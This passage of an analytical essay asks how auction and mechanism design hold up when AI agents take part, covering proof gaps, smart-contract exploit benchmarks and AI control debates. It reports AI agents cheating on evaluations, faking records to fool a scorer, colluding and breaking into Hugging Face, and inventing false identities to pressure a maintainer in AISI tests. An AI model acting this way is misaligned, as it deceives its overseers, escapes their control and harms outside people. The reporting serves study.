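When the Netherlands auctioned five mobile-phone licences in 2000, six companies competed and none could win more than one. One bidder, Telfort, wrote to another, Versatel, threatening to sue it for damages if it kept bidding. Disqualifying Telfort would have left five companies for five licences and ended the auction, so the threat of disqualification was hardly credible. Klemperer thinks that deterring such behaviour in that year's European sales might have taken fines of hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

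Participants can also exploit a regulator's power to rewrite the rules. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) show how a party can gain from a new technology that nobody uses. They call this result the Poisoned Apple effect, which was the paper's title when it first appeared in January 2026.

In their model, Alice and Bob each pick a language model to bargain for them. A regulator watches which models are available, works out what would happen under each possible set of market rules, and chooses the fairest. The rules settle such things as whether the two sides may exchange messages and how many rounds they have. Fairness in bargaining is

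1 − 4(p − ½)²,

where p is Alice's share. An equal split scores 1 and a 60–40 split scores 0.96.

In the paper's example, four models are available at first. The regulator's chosen rules give Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model, E.

1. If the regulator kept the old rules, Alice would use E and fairness would drop to 0.976.
2. The best alternative rules give a score of 0.990, so the regulator switches to those.
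3. Under the new rules neither side wants to use E, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

To measure how common this is, Shapira and colleagues used about 80,000 simulated games among 13 language models, which an earlier project by the same lead author had collected for another purpose. They took every possible subset of the models and added each missing model in turn, which gave 53,079 releases for each combination of game type and regulator's aim. Among the releases that helped one side and hurt the other, up to about three in ten led the regulator to change the rules even though nobody used the new model.

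Letting the regulator ban one model made this more common. In bargaining with a regulator who wanted fairness, the share rose from 25 to 41 per cent. A regulator with more options has more decisions that a release can alter, and the best response may be to ban a model other than the new one. The share eventually fell as the regulator gained the power to ban more models.

These figures don't show that anyone could do this on purpose. They count releases that happened to help either side, and nobody in the model decides whether to release anything. The regulator knows every payoff and reacts to tiny differences, such as 0.976 versus 0.990. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025. Shapira and colleagues say they found a weakness in a controlled setting, not a case from a real market.

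A regulator could defeat the tactic by promising never to respond to a release. But the old rules were no longer the best ones after 43 to 53 per cent of releases, so keeping this promise would often leave outdated rules in place.

### Tighter rules, open standards and umpires

Tighter rules are the remedy that best preserves a worst-case guarantee. The designer can remove a troublesome move from the message space, as the FCC did with free-form bids, and the proof then applies to a shorter list of moves. But she can remove only the moves she knows about, and some of those have legitimate uses. Klemperer doubts that rules could ban all signalling without becoming cumbersome enough to make the sale less efficient.

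Detailed requirements also discourage bidders. When the British government sold regional television franchises in 1991, it required every bidder to submit a detailed programming plan for the region. One company worked out that nobody else had prepared a plan for the Midlands, and it won that franchise with a bid of a twentieth of a penny per head. Several other regions sold for between £9 and £16 per head.

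An open standard, such as "no manipulation" or the law against fraud, covers moves that nobody foresaw, but people can't always tell in advance what it forbids. In the FCC auction, US West used the digits 378 in its bids to mean Rochester. NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011, which was also the number of a market, but apparently just as a signature. When Cramton and Schwartz searched the auction's 23,157 bids for retaliation, their program flagged 559, and they had to use their own judgement to reduce these to 37 bouts of retaliation.

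Courts are also slow. More than three years passed between Eisenberg's trades and the government's appeal brief. Fraud usually depends on what a person said and meant to do, which will be harder to establish if the owner of an AI agent told it only to make money and never knew how it did so.

An umpire can act much faster than a court, but has to be willing and able to act. The Dutch government had little reason to disqualify Telfort. Mango's managers paused their platform, but only in response to the exploit. An umpire also weakens the proof, because a bidder's payoff then depends on whether the umpire accepts its bid. An honest bidder whose bid looks suspicious might do better to change it. The designer can limit this problem by letting the umpire stop a sale but not pick the winner, although a losing bidder may then try to get the sale stopped.

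Klemperer would rather change the auction so that signals are less useful. In his "Anglo-Dutch" design, the price rises openly at first, and the remaining bidders then each make one final sealed offer. Nobody can punish a rival after that offer, so a division like the German one is harder to enforce in a one-off sale. But if the winner pays its own bid, bidding its true value is no longer a bidder's dominant strategy, and misjudging the competition can be expensive. When Brazil sold the bank Banespa by sealed bids, the Spanish bank BSCH paid more than 7 billion reais, over three times the next bid and about 5 billion more than it needed to. Under these rules, a system that forecasts its rivals better than people can would again have an advantage.

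## A proof about a model and the security of a running system

The theorem about the VCG auction describes an abstract game. A real sale has written rules, and even if they have no gaps, it also depends on a program that applies them, machines that run the program, and people who maintain the machines. A proof about one of these layers applies to the next only if someone also proves that the next layer behaves as the proof assumes.

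| Layer | What someone can prove or check | What that takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract game | honest bidding is a dominant strategy | bidders have no moves except bids, and the operator follows the rules |
| Written rules | the text gives the same winners and payments as the game | everyone reads the text the same way |
| Program | the code computes those winners and payments for every bid it accepts | the operating system, the network and the programmer's tools work as expected |
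| Machines | the hardware runs the code correctly | nobody can tamper with it or learn secrets by watching it |
| People | staff follow a procedure | nobody with access is dishonest, careless or deceived |

A program may not follow the auction's rules exactly. With many licences, finding the allocation with the highest total value can take far too long, so a programmer might take a shortcut and accept the largest bid first, then the next largest that still fits. Suppose P bids 10 for a pair of licences, and A and B each bid 8 for one of them. The shortcut gives P both licences. The program then charges P the loss it causes the others, which is 16, so P loses 6 by bidding honestly. If P had bid 7, A and B would have won and P would have lost nothing. The theorem about the VCG auction is still true, but it doesn't apply to this program, which doesn't always choose the allocation with the highest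 total value.

The programmer can close this gap by proving that the program's output equals g(m) for every combination of messages m. The strategy-proofness inequality then holds for the program's results too. But the proof covers only the output, not how long the program took, what it wrote in its logs or whether it crashed halfway. It also doesn't rule out an employee reading P's sealed bid and telling a rival, who can then push up P's bill.

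Bidders' own systems can also fail. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed the security of AI agents that buy, sell and pay. They examined pairs of layers in these systems, such as an agent's reasoning and the account it pays from, and found 12 routes by which a failure in one layer could harm the other while bypassing its defences. Three of the routes are more speculative than the rest. A strategy-proof auction doesn't protect a company whose agent bids the wrong amount because it read false instructions planted on a web page.

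### Attacks that left the mathematics true

Cryptographers have seen for decades that a system can be insecure even when its mathematics is sound. In RSA, a widely used encryption method, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. Working out the private key from the public one is as hard as factoring a very large number, and nobody knows how to do that quickly on an ordinary computer.

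Kocher (1996), in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, showed that an attacker may be able to find a secret key by measuring how long a computer takes to use it. A simple program goes through the key's binary digits, squaring a number at each digit and doing an extra multiplication whenever the digit is 1. If every operation took a microsecond, a key with 1,000 digits would take 1,500 microseconds if 500 of them were ones, and 1,510 if 510 were. In practice the time also depends on the message, so timing many messages reveals much more than the number of ones. The attack needs little computing power. It doesn't contradict the mathematics, which concerns an attacker who has only the public key and no timing measurements.

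*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) describes a Wi-Fi attack that exploited a gap between two security proofs. When a device joins a protected network, the two sides exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh secret key. The handshake had withstood attack for 14 years, and Vanhoef (2017) dates the proof that its key stays secret to 2005. According to Vanhoef's conference slides, the encryption method that uses the key also had a security proof.

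The encryption mixes each data packet with a secret sequence made from the key and a counter, and the counter must never repeat under the same key. An attacker could make a device reinstall the same key, which reset the counter. The device then used the same secret sequence on different packets.

To see why this is dangerous, suppose the encryption adds a secret number to each message. If bids of 40 and 55 both go out with 1,234 added, an eavesdropper sees 1,274 and 1,289. She can tell that the bids differ by 15, and if she learns one she knows the other.

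Both proofs were correct. The key did stay secret, and the encryption was secure as long as the counter didn't repeat, but nobody had proved that the handshake would never reset the counter. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested fixes, then in 2018 found new variants of the attack that got around them. Other researchers later built a mathematical model of the Wi-Fi standard in which an attacker can exploit a repeated counter. The attacks appeared in the model when the researchers left out the fixes, and they proved that certain fixes were enough to stop the attacks.

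### Sixteen faults in proved software

Programmers can also prove properties of the code itself and have another program check every step. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with proofs of this kind, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system is a group of computers that keep copies of the same data and should stay consistent even when some crash. A large auction site would probably run on one. The researchers read the code, fed the systems damaged and duplicated messages, and found 16 faults.

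| Where | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | the server treated one specially written request as several commands |
| Tools that check the proof | 3 | when part of the checker crashed, the tools reported that the program had passed |
| Specification, the statement of what the system should do | 2 | it didn't require the system to carry out each request only once |
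| The proved protocols for keeping the copies consistent | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 faults in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Auction theory doesn't model crashes, but a bidder who could bring down an open auction just after placing its own bid might win at a low price. An auction program that misread one request as several would also accept moves outside the designer's message space.

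The specification fault shows that a proof can be correct even when the specification omits a property that matters. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed the check. An auction on such a system might charge a winner twice. IronFleet's developers didn't consider the omission a fault, because they had never meant the specification to cover duplicates.

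The study still reflects well on proofs. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for faults in the proved systems, including their protocols, and found none in the protocols, which are notoriously difficult to program. They also read a year of fault reports for four unproved systems and found 12 protocol faults, with at least one in each system. The comparison is rough, because the unproved systems were large products with many users and the proved ones were research prototypes. But among the proved systems, IronFleet had the least unproved code, and the researchers found no faults in its connecting code.

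Fonseca and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. A mistake in proved code survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the checker, happens to hide it, whereas a single mistake is enough to cause a bug in unproved code.

A proof also narrows the search for the remaining faults. The parts where the faults turned up usually came to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs assumed to be correct. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for those parts that detects 13 of the 16 faults. Some of the tests duplicate and reorder messages or simulate disk errors. Others check whether the checker rejects a false statement, or whether the proof still passes after the program is deliberately broken. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, thinks that programs implementing one of these protocols would have vastly more faults without a formal specification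 to start from, but that the code is still only as good as its programmers' assumptions.

Most of the faults Fonseca and colleagues found would cause trouble only after an unlucky crash or an odd message. The one message in a billion that triggers a fault seldom occurs by accident, but a participant who is searching for it has to find it only once.

### How well AI agents find faults in financial programs

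Smart contracts, the blockchain programs behind exchanges and lending services like Mango Markets, are a good place to measure this kind of search. They hold and move money without anyone's approval, anyone can inspect their code, and the value of a fault is the amount of money it would let someone take. The researchers worked on private copies of the blockchains, so no real money was at risk.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a test built from contracts that thieves had robbed. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, ran an updated version on newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI and two partners released another test, EVMbench, in February 2026. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, repeated it and added recent thefts that no model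 could have seen in training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, also tested whether agents can repair faults in the contracts.

| Test | Contracts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, December 2025 | 405 robbed between 2020 and 2025 | ten models between them robbed 207 (51%) |
| | 34 robbed after the models' training data ended | three models between them robbed 19 (56%) |
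| | 2,849 recent ones with no known fault | two new faults |
| EVMbench, February 2026 | 120 faults from code-review contests | best agent found 45.6%, and robbed 72.2% of a selected subset |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22 robbed after mid-February 2026 | best agent found 65% of faults, but all 110 attempts at theft failed |
| Cheng and colleagues, May 2026 | 12 with thefts reported after 1 January 2026 | Mythos Preview robbed all 12 |
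| CyberChainBench, June 2026 | 541 robbed between 2020 and 2026 | best scores 37.5% for finding faults, 43.7% for theft, 23.4% for repair |

Differences between the tests may explain the apparent contradiction between the 110 failures and the 12 successes. Peng and colleagues gave their agents no hints and made them prepare every step themselves. Cheng and colleagues allowed eight attempts per contract and used a much stronger model. Both groups also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic was testing its own product, and Zhou works for BlockSec, a security firm whose business depends partly on clients wanting more than an automated check.

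The percentages also measure different things. The 43.7 per cent for theft in CyberChainBench is the average share of the original thief's profit that the agents took after being told which function was faulty. Memory of older cases also helped. Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.3 per cent of the faults in older cases and 20.9 per cent in those from 2025 onwards, though its theft score fell much less, from 44.9 to 38.8.

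All but one of these tests used only contracts already known to be faulty, so their success rates don't show how many working contracts an agent could rob. The exception, a test on 2,849 contracts in October 2025, found very little. GPT-5's search cost $3,476 and turned up faults worth $3,694. But newer models cost less for the same work. Xiao and colleagues calculated that the number of tokens (units of text) a Claude model needed for a successful theft had fallen by about 70 per cent over four generations.

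Defence lags behind attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped the attack in 98.9 per cent of cases, but only 1.1 per cent of them also left the contract working for ordinary users. In 388 of the 541 cases, nobody could have repaired the contract because its code could not be changed once it went live.

CyberChainBench also sorts the faults by cause. Accounting errors, where the program's own arithmetic is wrong, make up 32 per cent, and a proof that the program follows its rules could catch these. Another 23 per cent are in contracts that relied on a price an attacker could briefly distort. Those contracts may have followed their rules exactly, but it was a mistake to rely on that price.

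### A claim that someone can test

An auctioneer who advertises a "provably manipulation-proof" sale is making a claim about five layers, but her proof covers only one. She could make a more useful claim by listing her assumptions, saying how she checks each one, and limiting what she or the bidders lose if one is false. Part of the list for the two-licence sale might look like this.

| Assumption | Check | Limit on the loss |
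|---|---|---|
| The program finds the best allocation | a second team's program recalculates the result | no licence changes hands until the two agree |
| Nobody reads a bid before the sale closes | the system records every access to the bids | no bidder ever pays more than its own bid |
| Each name belongs to a different owner | bidders submit ownership papers | a minimum price of 2 per licence |
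| The system stays up until the close | testers send it damaged, duplicated and late messages | after a failure, bidding reopens for a fixed time |

The minimum price wouldn't have stopped Q from winning under two names, but Q would have paid 4 instead of nothing.

Designers can only check assumptions that somebody has thought of. Before Kocher's paper, few would have listed the time a calculation takes among their assumptions. A limit on losses is more valuable because it can work without anyone knowing which assumption failed. Suppose a lending program holds $10 million and lets at most $200,000 leave in any hour. If its managers can stop it within three hours of a theft starting, they lose at most $600,000, whatever the fault was.

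A limit on how fast money can leave gives a worst-case guarantee with far fewer assumptions than a proof about the whole program. The limit may take only a few lines of code, which are much easier to prove correct. It has to cover every way money can leave, and it has to count all accounts together, or a thief could get around it by opening more accounts. It also delays honest users. A depositor who wants $1 million back has to wait several hours, and much longer if everyone else wants to leave too.

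### Formal guarantees for AI systems

Some researchers want proofs of this kind for AI systems themselves. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that mathematical proof is the only path to controlling AI that matches or exceeds people. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues described three things such a proof would need in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The first is a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the outside world. The second is a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. The third is a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

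Security proofs have the same appeal as worst-case mechanism design. A proof covers every case in the model, however clever the system is, while tests cover only the situations testers try, and a capable system may behave differently when it isn't being tested. A proof may also be much easier to check than to find, so people could use a powerful AI to write one without having to trust the AI.

Critics concentrate on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs work well for programs, but that nobody can describe or measure the physical world accurately enough to be as certain about it. To prove that a system can't help anyone make a dangerous virus, for example, a researcher would need a reliable model of how viruses affect the human body. Writing the specification is just as difficult, because it has to define harm precisely.

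Supporters can reply that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for a range of possibilities, and a monitor can switch the system to a safer mode when events fall outside that range. This is a good answer where harm is gradual and measurable, as with the lending program's hourly limit. It is much weaker where one action does all the damage, or where the system can influence the monitor's data.

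Fonseca and colleagues found no faults in the proved protocols, which is a reason to prove as much as possible. But they did find faults where the proofs relied on assumptions about the network, the disk and what the developers intended, and a model of the whole world needs far more such assumptions than a model of a system for copying data. The proposal is therefore most convincing for narrow digital tasks. An auctioneer can reasonably ask for a proof that her program computes the published formula, but to prove that no bidder will ever profit by cheating, she would need a complete list of what bidders can do.

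## Whether AI participants look for moves outside the model

No designer has a complete list of what bidders can do, but a move missing from the model does no harm until a bidder finds and uses it. When bidders have a dominant strategy, skill at choosing among the modeled moves gives them no advantage, but skill at finding other moves still can. Harm also depends on willingness, which here means that a system uses such a move after finding it, whatever it feels, if anything.

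A participant may be good at finding moves outside the model but unwilling to use them, like a security auditor, or willing to use them but unable to find any, like some dishonest bidders. The agents that stole from private copies of smart contracts were good at finding faults, but their testers had told them to look. Most of the models that Zeng and Rudzicz offered secret tools were willing to collude, but they didn't have to find the means themselves. In the summer of 2026, several AI agents under test found moves outside the model themselves and used them, although nobody had asked them to.

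### A test score that depends on cheating

METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on a set of software tasks. METR uses the tasks to estimate a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the set has over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

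METR says a model cheats when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how it scores such attempts.

| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
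| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as success | over 270 hours | |

The way testers score cheating can change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its pass rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if the tester excludes the five cheating attempts, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length are beyond its horizon under the first method and within it under the other two.

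METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure. On several long tasks, it had no data left after it excluded the cheating. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it thinks the wording of prompts and tasks also affects the rate. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

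### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The instructions said that other approaches would fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings from six days of work at OpenAI.

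OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but on 8 July one of them began leaving messages in a shared software store. Other agents found them and replied. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours the agents had a method that produced the right answer to any task.

The agents didn't simply submit the answer, because they had concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had got its answer by cheating. Hundreds of agents then worked on disguising the cheat, including by faking records of their actions and learning how the scorer worked. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped that files there would reveal more about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer never read the records, so the cheat would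 have worked from the start.

These agents still cheated when threatened with a check, and the threat led them to attack the check. An auctioneer who announces that software will look for suspicious bids should expect some bidders to study that software.

Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. Agents recruiting for these experiments looked for others with little budget left, and one told a candidate it no longer had a score to lose. Theories of collusion usually assume that each member must gain from colluding or be bribed, but these agents sacrificed their own tasks without payment. A researcher at OpenAI noted that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which might explain this behavior.

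The evidence has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased OpenAI model accounted for the rest. The researchers couldn't rule out that Sol misled them. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details.

### Ten runs out of 122

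The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a similar incident later that month. According to its *Incident Report*, seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks across 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
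|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| the five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent came up with the false-name tactic on its own, in a setting unrelated to auctions.

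The ten runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort.

AISI's set-up made such behaviour more likely. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. It didn't tell the agents not to deceive people or act against outsiders, and it can't yet say when they understood that their targets were real. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. But some agents went beyond what was permitted even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

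### Odd offers in a coffee market

A participant that can search automatically for unexpected moves doesn't need to be inventive to find them. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues tested this at Microsoft in a market with one buyer and one seller. The seller has ten coffee beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8, so any price between $4 and $8 benefits both.

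When the researchers asked a model for bargaining tactics, it proposed familiar ones, such as opening with an extreme offer, and the sellers mostly resisted them. The researchers then gave a model 2,500 Wikipedia articles on varied subjects and had it turn each one into about 12 tactics. In one tactic, based on an article about neural networks, the buyer claims that its payment software is mathematically unable to pay more than $3 a bean. If the seller agrees to sell all ten beans at that price, it loses $10 and the buyer gains $50.

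With GPT-5 as the buyer, these tactics made Gemini 2.5 Flash sell at a loss in 0.2 per cent of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5 per cent, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1 per cent. Without the tactics, GPT-5 played 1,000 rounds against itself and neither side made a loss. That is unlikely to be luck, since a seller that loses money 0.5 per cent of the time has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a loss.

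The losses were rare for the better models, but the rates are averages over about 30,000 tactics, most of which presumably failed. A buyer that reused only the successful tactics could do better than average, at least until the seller's owner noticed.

The researchers told the buyer which tactic to use, so the experiment doesn't measure whether the buyer would choose it on its own. The experiment does show that a market can allow moves that bargaining theory leaves out. The theory treats an offer as a price, but here the words around the price changed the outcome. A bidder couldn't tell a story about payment software in an auction that accepts only numbers, but might still tell it to a rival somewhere else.

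### How much the exceptions matter

Most agents stayed within the rules. AISI found nothing out of bounds in 112 of its 122 runs, and OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board. Many of those 1,200 found the board while already looking for a way to cheat, so they weren't typical. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, over 90 per cent soon joined in, although they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

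The most common excuse for the agents is that their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken in the specified way. An agent given such a task can only fail or cheat, so the test is little evidence of how it would behave in ordinary work.

Real owners also give impossible instructions, though. If a company tells its agent to get both licences for 5 when its rivals have bid 6, no honest bid can achieve this. The agent then has the same choice as the agents in ExploitGym, and the company may not know that the task is impossible.

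Low rates of exploitation are also less reassuring in a large market. If each of 200 bidders independently had a 1 per cent chance of exploiting a fault, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one did. Copies of the same model probably don't act independently. There would then be more sales in which no bidder exploited a fault, but when one copy did, many others might too.

The best reason to think these rates aren't fixed is that training can change a model's willingness to cheat. METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder. Developers might then be able to train it out. METR considers it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI detected and reported it. But it would be more worried if future models seemed to behave much better, because they might only have learned to avoid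 detection. Ordinary tests before release can't settle whether a lower rate of detected cheating means that models cheat less or hide it better.

### Fixing the rules or the participants

People have long disputed whether to rely on better rules or better participants. The blog post *Confucianism in AI Alignment* illustrates the dispute with a company that promotes the people who do best in management exercises. Candidates learn to game the exercises, and the company ends up with bad managers. In the post's simplified version of Chinese thought, Confucians would want virtuous candidates who don't abuse the rules, while Legalists would want rules that nobody can abuse.

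The post sides with the Legalists because rules also select people. Suppose nobody games the exercises on purpose, but ten of the 100 candidates happen to have a habit that the exercises overrate. If the company promotes the ten highest scorers, it may promote those ten. Training an AI system is similar because it keeps whatever settings score well. A flawed score will favour behaviour that exploits the flaw, whether or not the system plans to.

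Markets could also select for agents that exploit loopholes. If owners keep the trading agents that earn most and drop the rest, such agents will become more common, even if no owner asked for one. Participants' willingness to exploit loopholes is therefore partly a result of the rules, so a designer can't treat it as fixed.

Sceptics in the comments on the post replied that "make the right rules" is no more helpful than telling a programmer to write correct software. Rules are never exactly what their designers want, and they don't reliably control people, so one commenter asked why they should control machines with general intelligence. The post's author agreed with much of this, saying that clever mechanism design alone, applied to AI systems with unknown goals, would probably fail without a full theory of human values. But the author added that designers have options with AI that they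 lack with people, such as running many copies and checking afterwards exactly what each one did.

Another commenter worried that an overseer who relies only on rules has to keep anticipating the system's moves, whereas a system that shares the overseer's aims can do the right thing in situations that neither of them foresaw. This is a good argument for the commenter's recommendation to work on the system's character as well as the rules. But it helps an auctioneer only a little, because she can't train other people's agents and has no reliable way to check who trained them.

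### Participants that can do without the mechanism

Rules and rewards influence a participant only if it wants something from the people who control these. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists incentive methods among the ways to control an advanced AI. These methods place the AI in a setting where it has strong reasons of its own not to do harm. The strength of those reasons depends on what else the AI could do.

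In the licence sale, P gains 4 by bidding honestly. Suppose it could instead break into the auction software and take both licences, worth 10 to it, with a chance s of getting away with it. If it fails, it loses L. Honesty is better for P only if

10s − (1 − s)L < 4.

If s is one half, a loss of just over 2 is enough to deter P. The loss has to be more than 50 if s is 90 per cent, and more than 590 if s is 99 per cent. If P is certain to succeed, no threat will work. The VCG auction's proof covers only other bids, so it gives no information about s or L. L also can't exceed what someone can take away from P. A company can lose its money and its right to trade, and its managers can go to prison, but an anonymous agent with a temporary account can lose only its deposit.

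Bostrom worries about a system for which s is close to 1 and on which nobody can impose L. According to the technology-ethics institute IEET's account of his argument, a superintelligent system could have a decisive advantage over people and may then be impossible to constrain. It might also pursue its reward directly. Shortform's *How to Control AI* gives the example of an AI that builds a robot to keep pressing its reward button and locks people out of the building.

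No system in the 2026 incidents was close to this. People still controlled the computers the agents ran on. AISI shut down its runs within an hour of the alarm, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. The attempts to fake records for the scorer resemble Bostrom's reward button on a small scale, because the agents tried to manipulate the measurement instead of doing the work.

Bergemann and colleagues argue that incentives can work on AI systems, as they do in auctions, even if we don't know the systems' inner workings. This requires only that a system's choices be coherent, so that an observer can describe it as if it were pursuing something. They use "preference" as shorthand for a stable pattern of choices. They see research into the inner workings of AI as a complement to their approach.

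The Hugging Face agents fit this view fairly well. They went to great lengths to get a passing score, so incentives clearly affected them. But the incentives made cheating attractive, and a larger reward could have made this worse.

In one of their models, Bergemann and colleagues note that rewards for AI agents can be free and unlimited, so a developer could try to prevent cheating by raising the reward for success. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time and cheating 30 per cent of the time, with a loss of 10 whenever cheating fails. With a reward of 30, honesty earns 3 on average and cheating earns 2, but with a reward of 100, honesty earns 10 and cheating earns 23. Raising the reward helps only when honest work is more likely to succeed than cheating, which is never true of an impossible task.

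An auctioneer can't set her bidders' rewards in this way, because the agents belong to other people. She can choose what they might win, take a deposit from them, and make the software harder to break into. She can't control what an agent's owner has told it to achieve, or what losses it may accept in doing so.

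## Simple and transparent formats

An auctioneer can't decide what other people's agents want, but she can choose the format of her sale. The usual advice is to keep it simple, which can mean three things. A format can be easy to reason about, so bidders see their best strategy without much thought. It can be easy to check, so they would notice if the operator broke the rules. Or it can offer few moves, so there is less to misuse. A shop's price tag is simple in all three ways. The sealed second-price auction has short rules and gives each bidder one move, but people often bid wrongly in it and can't see whether the operator has cheated.

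### Seeing that honesty is best

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, gave "easy to reason about" a formal definition. A strategy S is obviously dominant if, for every alternative S′,

best possible payoff from S′ ≤ worst possible payoff from S,

judged from the earliest point at which the two strategies part. The best and worst cases cover everything that chance and the other participants might still do. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant always has an obviously dominant strategy. Ordinary strategy-proofness compares two messages against the same moves by the others, whereas this test gives the deviation its luckiest case and honesty its unluckiest.

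Suppose a bidder values an item at 10. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises from zero, bidders can drop out permanently at any time, and the remaining bidder pays the price at which the last rival quit. The honest strategy is to stay until the price reaches 10.

| Where the strategies part | Worst result of honesty | Best result of the deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price auction: bid 10 or bid 11 | 0 (a rival bids more) | almost 10 (rivals bid almost nothing) |
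| Clock at 6: stay until 10 or quit now | 0 | 0 |
| Clock at 11: quit now or stay | 0 | 0 (a rival wins) |

Of the two auctions, only the clock passes the test. Bidding 10 is still a dominant strategy in the sealed auction, but to see this, the bidder has to compare 10 with the alternative bid under each possible set of rival bids, which Li calls contingent reasoning.

A bidder who can't do this might confuse the second-price auction with a third-price auction, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. In both, a winner pays no more than it bid and a loser pays nothing. But if the rivals bid 12 and 3, a bidder who values the item at 10 and bids 13 gains 7 in the third-price auction and loses 2 in the second-price one. Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it remains best under every confusion of this kind.

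Li tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. In the first five sealed auctions, the price differed from what honest bidding would have produced by an average of $8.04, compared with $3.19 in the clock auctions. In the next five, the average errors fell to $4.99 and $1.77. These errors are large, since an honest winner could expect to make only about $4. In another test, students who submitted rankings of four cash prizes failed to reach the honest outcome in 36 per cent of games, compared with 7 per cent when they took turns picking a prize.

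Many useful rules have no obviously strategy-proof version. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski showed this for stable matching in general in *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (2015), and Li showed it for top trading cycles with three or more participants. Suppose three people own houses A, B and C, and the owner of A likes B best, then C. If she says so, the other two may swap houses and leave her with A. If she claims to like C best, she may get C. Whoever answers first faces the same problem.

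### Groups that can't pay each other

Li also proved that no group can deviate from honest play in an obviously strategy-proof format and leave every member strictly better off. The first member to deviate can't gain, because the best outcome it could get by deviating at that point is no better than the worst it could get by staying honest.

Replacing the VCG auction with a clock that shows one price per licence would have stopped the trick that A and B used in the two-licence sale. P needs both licences, so it stays until the price reaches 5. A and B value a licence at 3 each. If they are honest, they quit at 3 and P pays 6. If they hold out together until P leaves, each pays 5 and loses 2. Q's use of two false names would fail in the same way.

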